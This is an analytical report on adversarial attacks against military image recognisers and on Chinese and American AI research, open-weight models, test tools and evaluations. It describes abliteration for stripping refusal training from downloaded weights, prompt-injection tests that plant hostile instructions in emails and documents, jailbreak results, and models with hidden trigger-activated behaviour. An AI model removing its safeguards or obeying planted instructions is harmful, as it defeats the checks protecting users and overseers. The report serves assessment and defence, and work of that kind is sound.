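A change of size 0.64 moves the picture by 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, this lowers the share of "truck" labels from 90% to 50%, level with "bus". Any smaller change leaves "truck" ahead, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

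The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so a recogniser that mistakes a bus for a truck can have its mistake certified. It also applies to one picture at a time, so an air force would have to compute R for each. The recogniser can process only a limited number of noisy copies, so pA and pB are estimates and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the guarantee as probabilistic.

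A radius of 0.64 is also very small compared with the change a coat of paint makes to an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of one step on a screen with 256 levels of brightness. A patch of just 20 by 20 pixels that shifts each of its values by half the scale has a size of about 17, or about 27 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not establish whether such a patch would work. The certificate is relevant to slight tampering with the video signal but hardly relevant to zebra stripes.

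More noise gives a larger radius if the shares stay the same, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, which usually lowers pA. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model was both correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5 on 49% of pictures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training to get larger radii, and results that show the method's limits.

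### Does the literature hand rivals a means of attack?

Publications on these attacks openly discuss their military use. In 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes attacks on vehicle detection as having "a huge impact on military applications", and *VFACamou* (2026) presents wearable patterns as a way to evade reconnaissance drones. The methods are also easy to try. Lyu and colleagues published their code, and designing the camouflage took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

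Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work from the distances at which large surveillance aircraft operate. They also calculated that even if a patch fooled the recogniser 99% of the time, the recogniser would still detect a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to track it. This seems to assume that the detections are evenly spaced. Successive frames look much alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps could be longer.

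A second sensor makes hiding harder still, because paint that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. An enemy can confuse radar with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, reflectors cut a radar recogniser's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. An enemy also has simpler options than adversarial patterns, such as covering a truck with a sheet. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an ordinary cyberattack on the AI is often more practical if the enemy can get into the computer system.

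Tests on commercial products have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes attacks that consistently fooled a production car's sign reader on the road, without access to its model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial systems but did much worse than expected overall. One likely reason is that these systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so a single detection can defeat an attempt to hide the sign. Drone software that stores a truck's position would have the same advantage.

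The attacker's biggest handicap may be uncertainty about whether the pattern will work. Shrestha and colleagues tried one decal on several models that mark out vehicles. Its success rate, minus that of an ordinary decal, was 13% on a model they had designed it against, 60% on one they had not, and less than 2% on another. An attacker without the enemy's model cannot tell which result to expect. Lyu and colleagues fooled three unfamiliar models, but all three shared the general design that their attack assumes, and a military recogniser might not. The uncertainty largely disappears if the enemy has built its recogniser on a public model, or if the attacker captures a drone and extracts the software. Du and colleagues cite similar cases to justify assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model.

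RAND's reassurance is also weaker for small drones than for high-flying aircraft. The patches in RAND's trial lost their effect above about 30 metres, but those of Du and colleagues worked at 40 and 60 metres, and many small drones fly that low. Published research could plausibly help a rival at such heights, especially against a drone with one camera and a familiar model. But the drone's owner can read the same papers and add a published pattern to the model's training images before a war begins. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has noticed the attack. A rival would therefore do better to use the published method to design a new pattern and keep it secret.

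### Does it hand them a test method?

An air force testing its own recogniser has most of what an attacker lacks, including the model, the cameras and the trucks, and can see at once whether a pattern worked. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, says that testing should include attacks on the AI component alongside traditional cybersecurity tests. Camouflage papers also promote this use. *RAUCA* (2024), an earlier paper by Lyu and the same three colleagues, acknowledges that attackers might exploit its method and suggests using the camouflage to test models before deployment and to retrain them. Lyu and colleagues make a similar case for their new method.

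The case for using published attacks as tests is stronger than the case for using them as weapons. A weapon has to work on an unknown model in conditions that the enemy partly controls, whereas a tester can try thousands of patterns on its own model until one reveals a fault. Retraining the model on the patterns that worked may also make it harder for American camouflage to fool.

A rival's testers can also use the papers to design the trials. They can learn from Shrestha and colleagues to compare each pattern with an ordinary one of the same size, and from Woo and Lee to print the patterns before deciding which is the most dangerous.

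A failed attack is the hardest result to interpret, because the tester may have made a mistake. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two models that differed only in the part that extracts features from the picture. At first the attack on one of them, Swin-T, succeeded 0.5% of the time, no better than an ordinary decal. The search for a good pattern had gone wrong, raising by 8% the loss it was supposed to reduce. After they changed the search method, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. An air force that had copied the first procedure and looked only at the success rate would have thought the model was immune and approved it.

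## Chinese military-linked authors in adversarial machine learning

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Harbin Institute of Technology, whose researchers helped test camouflage on a full-size Audi, is one of China's "Seven Sons of National Defense". Beihang University, where an earlier camouflage method originated, is another. The seven have close ties to the armed forces, but they also teach and publish like other universities. Anyone estimating how much the Chinese military understands about fooling image recognisers has to decide whether to count papers from these universities.

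Nobody appears to have published a count of military-linked Chinese authors in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Researchers have counted related sets of papers, such as all Chinese papers in the field, AI papers by army authors, and papers that American-funded scientists wrote with defence-linked institutions.

### How researchers make the counts

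The first step is to choose the papers. A keyword search is simple, but it misses papers that use unexpected words and includes papers that use the right words for a different subject. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) combines keywords with citation clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite other papers. Toner and Acharya did the work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

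They took their keywords from three overviews of AI safety, leaving out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning. They then listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 clusters by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of abstracts. The largest held 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. But clusters change as new papers cite old ones, and an update to CSET's map had replaced all eight before the study came out.

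A trained model can also pick the papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses one to identify AI safety papers in the database of over 280 million articles it maintains with CSET. ETO's *Documentation* gives the model's precision as 73% and its recall as 80%, so over a quarter of the papers it picks are on other subjects and it misses a fifth of those it should find. People also disagree about which papers belong. When ETO had two people label the same 256 articles, they agreed on 75% of them.

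Next, ETO's software matches authors to institutions using the address printed on each paper, and tries to merge different versions of an institution's name. If an army scientist also has a university post and lists only the university, the paper counts as civilian. About a fifth of the articles in the database have no author information.

The share of papers counted as military depends on which institutions are classed as military, and this choice can change the result more than any other. In an invented example, a search finds 1,000 papers. Twenty have an author at an army institution, such as the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers directly to China's Central Military Commission. Another 130 have no army author but at least one from a defence-linked university. The military share is 2% if only army institutions count and 15% if defence-linked universities count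 too.

The result also depends on how credit is divided among authors. If each of those 150 papers has five authors, only one of them military-linked, giving each author a fifth of the credit leaves military-linked authors with 30 papers, or 3%.

Real counts vary just as widely. Strider (2025), a company that sells security intelligence, found over 8,000 papers since 2020 that researchers in Britain had written with institutions it links to the Chinese army. Nearly 400 of them, about 5%, involved NUDT. The rest of the total depends on which other institutions Strider chose to include, and it has a commercial reason to include many. Such a list can easily become long, since at least 68 Chinese universities are officially part of the defence system or supervised by the defence industry agency, SASTIND, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

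### Counts of papers in the field

China now publishes more than the United States on attacking and defending machine learning models. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* lists 8,984 English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China and 6,064 with an author in the United States. China's output roughly doubled over the period, while American output fell by 9%. American papers were still cited more, averaging 43 citations each against 26 for Chinese papers. ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023), which used only the most cited tenth of papers, also ranked China first in "Adversarial AI - reverse engineering".

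The choice of topic matters a great deal. In ETO's *AI safety*, a broader category, the United States leads comfortably:

| Count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ETO: adversarial machine learning, 2019–2024 | 27% | 18% |
| ETO: the most cited tenth of those papers | 32% | 26% |
| ASPI: most cited tenth, 2018–2022 | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| ETO: AI safety, 2019–2024 | 12% | 21% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because ETO counts a joint paper once for each country and ASPI divides the credit among the authors. The size of the field is also uncertain. ETO's figures imply about 33,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, whereas Long, Gao and colleagues (2023) found 5,923 articles in Scopus for a survey of adversarial attacks. Differences in period and database must explain part of the gap. China's lead seems recent, because American papers clearly outnumbered Chinese ones up to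 2020 in Toner and Acharya's three clusters on robustness.

These figures do not separate military authors from civilian ones, but ETO's list of the ten most prolific organisations gives a rough upper limit for any single army institution. No army institution is on the list, and Wuhan University is tenth with 204 papers. If ETO matched the addresses correctly, NUDT published no more than 204, or about 2% of the Chinese total. Shanghai Jiao Tong University published 285. The House committee treats it as defence-linked because SASTIND helps to administer it, and counting it as military would add more papers than NUDT's entire output.

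Peng Cheng Laboratory is an even harder case because it works with NUDT and state-owned arms companies but also with Peking University and Tsinghua. It contributed to 48 of the most cited papers. The committee highlights it partly because it runs a cyber range, a network for practising attack and defence.

English-language counts also leave out most of what army authors publish. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) counted AI papers from 2010 to 2019 whose authors listed an army or police affiliation. It found 51,602 papers that appeared only in CNKI, a Chinese-language database, and 3,734 elsewhere, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The ratio may not hold for adversarial machine learning, but a small number of army papers in English is poor evidence that the army is uninterested in the subject. The study would be hard to repeat today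 because China has restricted foreign access to CNKI.

Some army papers were not about weapons, and authors at hospitals and other medical organisations contributed to 12% of the AI papers in CNKI. But Murdick and colleagues sorted 13,093 papers from the clusters most relevant to AI and found that 42% were on computer vision, including target and vehicle detection. Army researchers were therefore publishing heavily on the kind of system that adversarial examples attack.

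### The House committee's counts

The House committee counted joint papers, which are evidence of contact between researchers as well as competence. It found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese partners. Over 700 involved what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. That term covers army bodies, the Seven Sons (seven universities with ties to the arms industry), universities that SASTIND helps to administer, defence laboratories, state-owned arms companies, and the intelligence and security services.

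Accounts of the study disagree. The report says over 300 Pentagon grants were involved. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), raises the number of defence-linked papers to about 800 and values the funding at more than $2.5 billion. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives the same sum but attributes it to some 700 grants. The average grant would be about $8 million if there were 300 and under $4 million if there were 700. The $2.5 billion appears to cover whole projects, and much of that work may have had no Chinese partner.

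In December 2025 the committee and the House intelligence committee published a similar investigation, *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025). They found about 4,350 papers from the same two years that were written with Chinese partners and supported by the Department of Energy, under more than 730 awards and contracts. About 2,200 of the papers involved defence-linked institutions.

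The defence-linked share was about half in both studies, which may partly reflect how many of China's research universities fit the definition. If such institutions produce half of all Chinese papers in these subjects, American scientists who chose partners without regard to military ties would end up with the same share. The figures are evidence of unusual contact with the defence sector only if they exceed these institutions' share of Chinese papers.

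They are also a poor guide to policy in 2023 to 2025, because many of the grants began earlier and papers take time to get through review. They cover every science, from alloys to quantum sensors. The committee's example closest to AI assurance is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices with uncertain results. Its authors came from two American universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The US Navy funded it through a grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". That is a military subject, but the grant's title describes the Navy's purpose in funding a whole programme of work, and a single paper from it may contain only general mathematics.

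### What conferences add to reading

Joint papers often begin with a meeting, and AI researchers meet at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. NeurIPS (2026) describes its workshops as a less formal setting for exchanging ideas. A visitor at a workshop can find out which of many defences other laboratories actually use. Nobody appears to have measured how much people learn this way.

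The benefit may be modest for someone who only wants to repeat a published attack, because the NeurIPS handbook tells authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results and encourages them to submit their code. Reviewers have an additional advantage because they see papers before the public does. The handbook forbids them to use what they learn until it becomes public, but violations would be difficult to detect.

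Researchers also gain experience from competitions. In 2021 a contest at the computer vision conference CVPR invited entrants to fool an image recogniser by making large, visible changes, such as adding a shadow, that would not mislead a person. The best entry fooled it on about 91% of images. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), published by the American defence research organisation CNA, found that seven of the 38 people who wrote the paper summarising the contest were affiliated with the Chinese army. CNA pointed out that the army could use such a contest to improve either its attacks or its defences. Entrants also learn how their methods compare on the same task, which is hard to judge from papers that use different tests.

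In March 2026 NeurIPS briefly adopted a rule that would have kept many Chinese researchers out. Its handbook, published on 23 March, barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool to identify them. The tool covered more restrictions than the law required NeurIPS to apply, and so excluded companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link. The Wire China reported in April that the backlash among Chinese academics was continuing.

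NeurIPS now says that it welcomes submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals", as in previous years, and that its policy matches those of ACM and IEEE, professional societies that run many computing conferences. Its rule in 2025 and 2026 was therefore to exclude only those it had to exclude under US sanctions law. A military affiliation alone does not appear to disqualify an author. NUDT has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2015, but that is an export-control list, separate from the Treasury's sanctions lists.

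NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. A paper on making image-recognition systems resist altered images would not break that rule, even if its authors hoped to use the method in a drone.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the original rule "pointless and self-destructive" in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The rule would have done little to keep knowledge from the Chinese military, because excluded researchers could still have read the published papers. They might have missed some contacts and early access to results, but the conference would have lost their papers.

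### What an author's address can show

A military affiliation on a paper is good evidence that someone in the armed forces' research system knows the subject. For example, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) has at least one author at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The survey reviews 69 papers, found through Google Scholar, on attacks that work in the physical world. People working for the Chinese military had therefore read and organised the open literature. They also published the result in English, which lets American testers use it.

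Chinese army officers, defence engineers and academics worried that their own AI systems were vulnerable to adversarial examples, according to a CSET study of 58 articles they wrote from 2016 to 2020. More recent army writings are about attacking an opponent's AI. Defense One (2025) describes proposals to feed it corrupted examples, and to use coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

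Neither papers nor proposals show that the army uses these methods in its weapons or acceptance tests. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, based on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many Chinese defence experts feared their army trailed the American one in developing and fielding AI. Those articles are several years old, and experts who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress such a gap. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the Chinese army. Reading what officers write reveals more about their plans than counting their papers, but it cannot show which plans the army has carried out.

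Publications may also mislead readers about where the army's expertise lies. Murdick and colleagues think that researchers in the security forces probably avoid discussing specific applications in public, so an engineer who tests a deployed recognition system may publish nothing about it. ETO's *Documentation* for its paper counts says there is no way to know how much military research remains hidden, or how much it would change the figures.

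## Open-weight models, released tools and the flow from China to the United States

Releasing a model's weights gives a developer less control over what outsiders learn than publishing a paper, where it can choose what to leave out. Chinese army researchers have experimented on American models, and US government testers now do the same with Chinese models.

### What a download adds to a paper

A military can run a downloaded model on a network with no outside connection. Questions put to a hosted model go to someone else's computers, so a military can't use one for secret material. Researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wrote in 2025 that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information. According to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report,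 they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely within military networks. They could have done this without an outside service if they had used a good enough open-weight model.

Having the weights also lets testers control test conditions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and ran it on its own servers. CAISI used a version with less precise parameters, apparently the one Z.ai offers its own users, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its set-up.

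Evaluators had less freedom with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The evaluators could run only some cyber tests under the hosting arrangements, so they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

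The owner of a downloaded model can also retrain it and remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers that screen requests and replies, and these do not come with the download. Developers build others into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but the owner can remove these too. One technique, abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and edits it out of the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) jointly reported that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An engineer who does this learns how easily retraining can undo a safeguard, which a published description may not show.

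Downloaded model weights seldom come with the training data or the developer's record of failures, so whoever adopts the model still has to gather evidence that it is fit for a military job.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

ChatBIT is the best-known military use of a rival's open weights. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described building this chatbot on Meta's Llama (Reuters, in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). They retrained a 13-billion-parameter version on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's terms forbade military use, but RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that such terms are hard to enforce after release. ChatBIT clearly shows that military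 researchers have used open weights, but there is no public evidence that the army put it into service, or of how anyone would have decided whether it was fit for use.

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, judged in *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025) that PLA intelligence tools very likely drew on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. By then, PLA buyers were asking for Chinese models by name. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. One unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*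 found that some powerful institutions in China remained sceptical that DeepSeek was useful to the military.

Because the Chinese army has switched to DeepSeek, American engineers can download the models it is building on and develop attacks against them. The jailbreak results for DeepSeek's R1-0528 came from tests by NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Chinese engineers can do the same with OpenAI's open-weight models, which have attracted significant interest from the US military and its contractors, according to CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026). In either case, military retraining could change the model enough that an attack developed on the public version no longer works.

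American models can also reach the PLA through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the technique. Closed models can be distilled too, but this counts as an open channel only if the owner permits it. US intelligence agencies accuse six Chinese companies of "malicious" extraction from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China rejects such accusations.

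Two of the papers describe systems like the drone with the image recogniser. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when their communications were cut. The Academy of Military Science put a target recogniser on tactical hardware for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not report that the larger model was American in either case, so these examples show only that army researchers use a widely known technique.

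A distilled recogniser also needs its own tests, because it inherits only some of the larger model's abilities. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that distillation may also remove the larger model's safeguards.

### Test tools anyone can install

The US government has released software made specifically for assurance. In December 2021 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a set of public tools from its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme (DARPA, 2021). The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, said the aim was to "get the knowledge out so developers can build systems that are defended" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In the announcement, which the government technology publication MeriTalk quoted, he said that GARD was following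 the example of cryptography and trying to create a community that openly exchanges ideas and tools.

A later effort, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), belongs to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains that Pentagon programmes had been building separate test tools that might not work together. JATIC supplies common tools, many of them open source. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* gives public instructions, and the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a slide deck cleared for release, lists further tools.

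| Tool | Programme | What it measures or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | GARD | How well a defence withstands repeatable attacks |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM, extended by GARD | Resistance to altered inputs, corrupted training data, theft of the model through queries, and attacks on the privacy of training data |
| APRICOT | GARD | Pictures of physical adversarial patches, for testing detectors |
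| DataEval | JATIC | Bias, duplicates and outliers in a dataset, its lowest achievable error, and how far operational data differ from training data |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | JATIC | Performance under realistic disturbances, such as blur |
| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | JATIC | Which parts of a picture influenced the output |
| HEART | JATIC | A selection of ART's attacks, adapted for uses such as drones and surveillance |
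| RealLabel | JATIC | Probable mistakes in a dataset's labels |

DataEval shows how much judgement can be built into such software. Its bias tools look for correlations that a model could use as a shortcut. For example, if most of the pictures of trucks came from a snowy base, the model might learn to label anything on snow as a truck. Its feasibility tools estimate the lowest error rate that any model could achieve with the available pictures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are so blurred that trucks and buses look identical, and 60 of these show trucks. A model does best by labelling all 100 as trucks, which gets 40 wrong. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other 900, its error rate will be 4%, so an air force that demands 99% accuracy would need a better camera to get clearer pictures.

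A foreign test office could use all of this on its own images. *Armory-library*, the public successor to GARD's original software, installs with a one-line command. The main omissions are military data, passing scores, and the results of American tests. Draper said a related programme would address the military more specifically. It is not known whether any Chinese test office runs these tools, because free software can be used without leaving a public record.

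AI laboratories also release safety software. Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that labels a request or reply as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards, and Alibaba has released a similar one, Qwen3Guard. Both help screen what a chatbot says, but they don't help a system distinguish trucks from buses.

Evaluation suites are more relevant because they include the procedure for running a test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 partly with Inspect, the British framework, and rebuilt ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to run on Inspect. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and scores the model on how far it gets towards taking control of the program. Chinese testers can run the same benchmark, but CAISI keeps some of its other tests private.

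### What Americans learn by testing Chinese models

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the largest family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. American testers can therefore examine capable foreign models, and military testers can learn from the results.

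To compare models that took different tests, CAISI treats them like students in an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates a model's ability from its pattern of passes and failures, then converts it into a rating on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time. DeepSeek V4's performance also varied by subject, which a single rating doesn't show. It solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems and an estimated 32% of a set of hacking challenges.

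The same study illustrates the value of withholding test material from developers. V4 matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own tests, but was about eight months behind in CAISI's. On a public science benchmark, V4 scored 90% against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 60%. Developers may train on public questions, even by accident, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, because V4 also trailed by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which are public.

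GLM-5.2's safeguards looked stronger or weaker depending on which requests the testers chose. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks without that framing. SaferAI, a nonprofit, reported no refusals on its own cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. It selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none worked. Against software that kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. A commander's AI assistant that reads captured documents would face the same threat from an opponent who can keep trying new attacks.

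Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so English tests alone would have understated its censorship in Chinese.

All these assessments are public. They also tell Chinese developers, free of charge, where their models fail.

### Chinese work on frontier risk

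Chinese testers have reached some similar conclusions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAISI found the same fault in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

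Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and publishes regularly in English. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Their subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing for power-seeking. Concordia also tests models, and its results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes in measurement, because Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July.

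Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Lab, which evaluated 18 models in 2025. He has called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper and Mindermann list 14 committee members, five of them from Chinese organisations. American researchers can therefore question some of the leading Chinese specialists directly.

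Chinese companies' practices are also becoming visible. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, after finding that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws.

Even the Chinese army publishes work that Americans could use. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University proposed protecting models from copying by masking information in their outputs. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation have an interest in such protection.

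### Language, access and suspicion

American engineers have to find this work before they can learn from it. Most papers by Chinese army authors appear only in Chinese, and few people have the job of choosing which to translate. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist in Washington, does this for a roughly weekly newsletter. Ding's readers chose the topic of the issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which covers a new round of safety assessments by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. For that issue, Ding translated a safety report that CAICT wrote in November 2025. Machine translation now makes such a report easy to read, but someone still has to know that it exists and be able to get a copy.

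In April 2023, CNKI, the main Chinese research database, cut foreign universities off from some of its collections. CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). The Chinese regulator cited personal data and sensitive information about scientific achievements, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. American use of the database may also have contributed. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* describes a Wall Street Journal report that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed Beijing.

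The restrictions have since eased, at least for some users. The University of California regained access to the suspended databases, including dissertations, in March and April 2024, according to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The audit had not affected its access to journals, although CNKI had removed some articles over copyright. A library can't tell from its subscription whether China still withholds particular military papers.

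Suspicion of Chinese sources is a growing obstacle to the flow of models and research to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This risk is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons, because a hidden behaviour might appear only after a rare trigger. It is a weaker reason to ignore Chinese research, since American laboratories can repeat published experiments on their own models or study Chinese models on isolated computers.

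Political pressure could reduce the supply of open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese and US governments both signalled that they might restrict open weights, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Concordia judged in its October newsletter that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight releases.

### Is the exchange lopsided?

Open-weight models now flow mainly from China to the United States. The two House committees found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy. Research on attacks and defences flows in both directions, and China publishes more of it.

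The Pentagon, by contrast, publishes its military test manuals and much of its test software, while Americans learn about PLA test methods largely from procurement notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These documents show what the PLA wants to buy but contain little about how it decides that a system works.

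Judging by what is available to each side, the exchange on assurance probably favours China's armed forces, which can read American rules and run American test tools on their own systems. The record of actual use points the other way. The public evidence of Chinese military use concerns American models rather than American test tools, while US government testers have repeatedly downloaded Chinese models and published what they found.

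## Chinese participation in international AI standards

Chinese and American engineers also write documents on AI assurance together in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its standards are civilian and voluntary, but arms companies can also buy and follow them.

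### From proposal to standard

The members of SC 42 are countries. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States and runs the committee's secretariat. China's representative is a government body, the Standardization Administration of China, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. In September 2025, the committee had 49 countries as full members and 26 as observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Over 800 experts were working on its documents, and about 250 attended a typical full meeting, half of them online.

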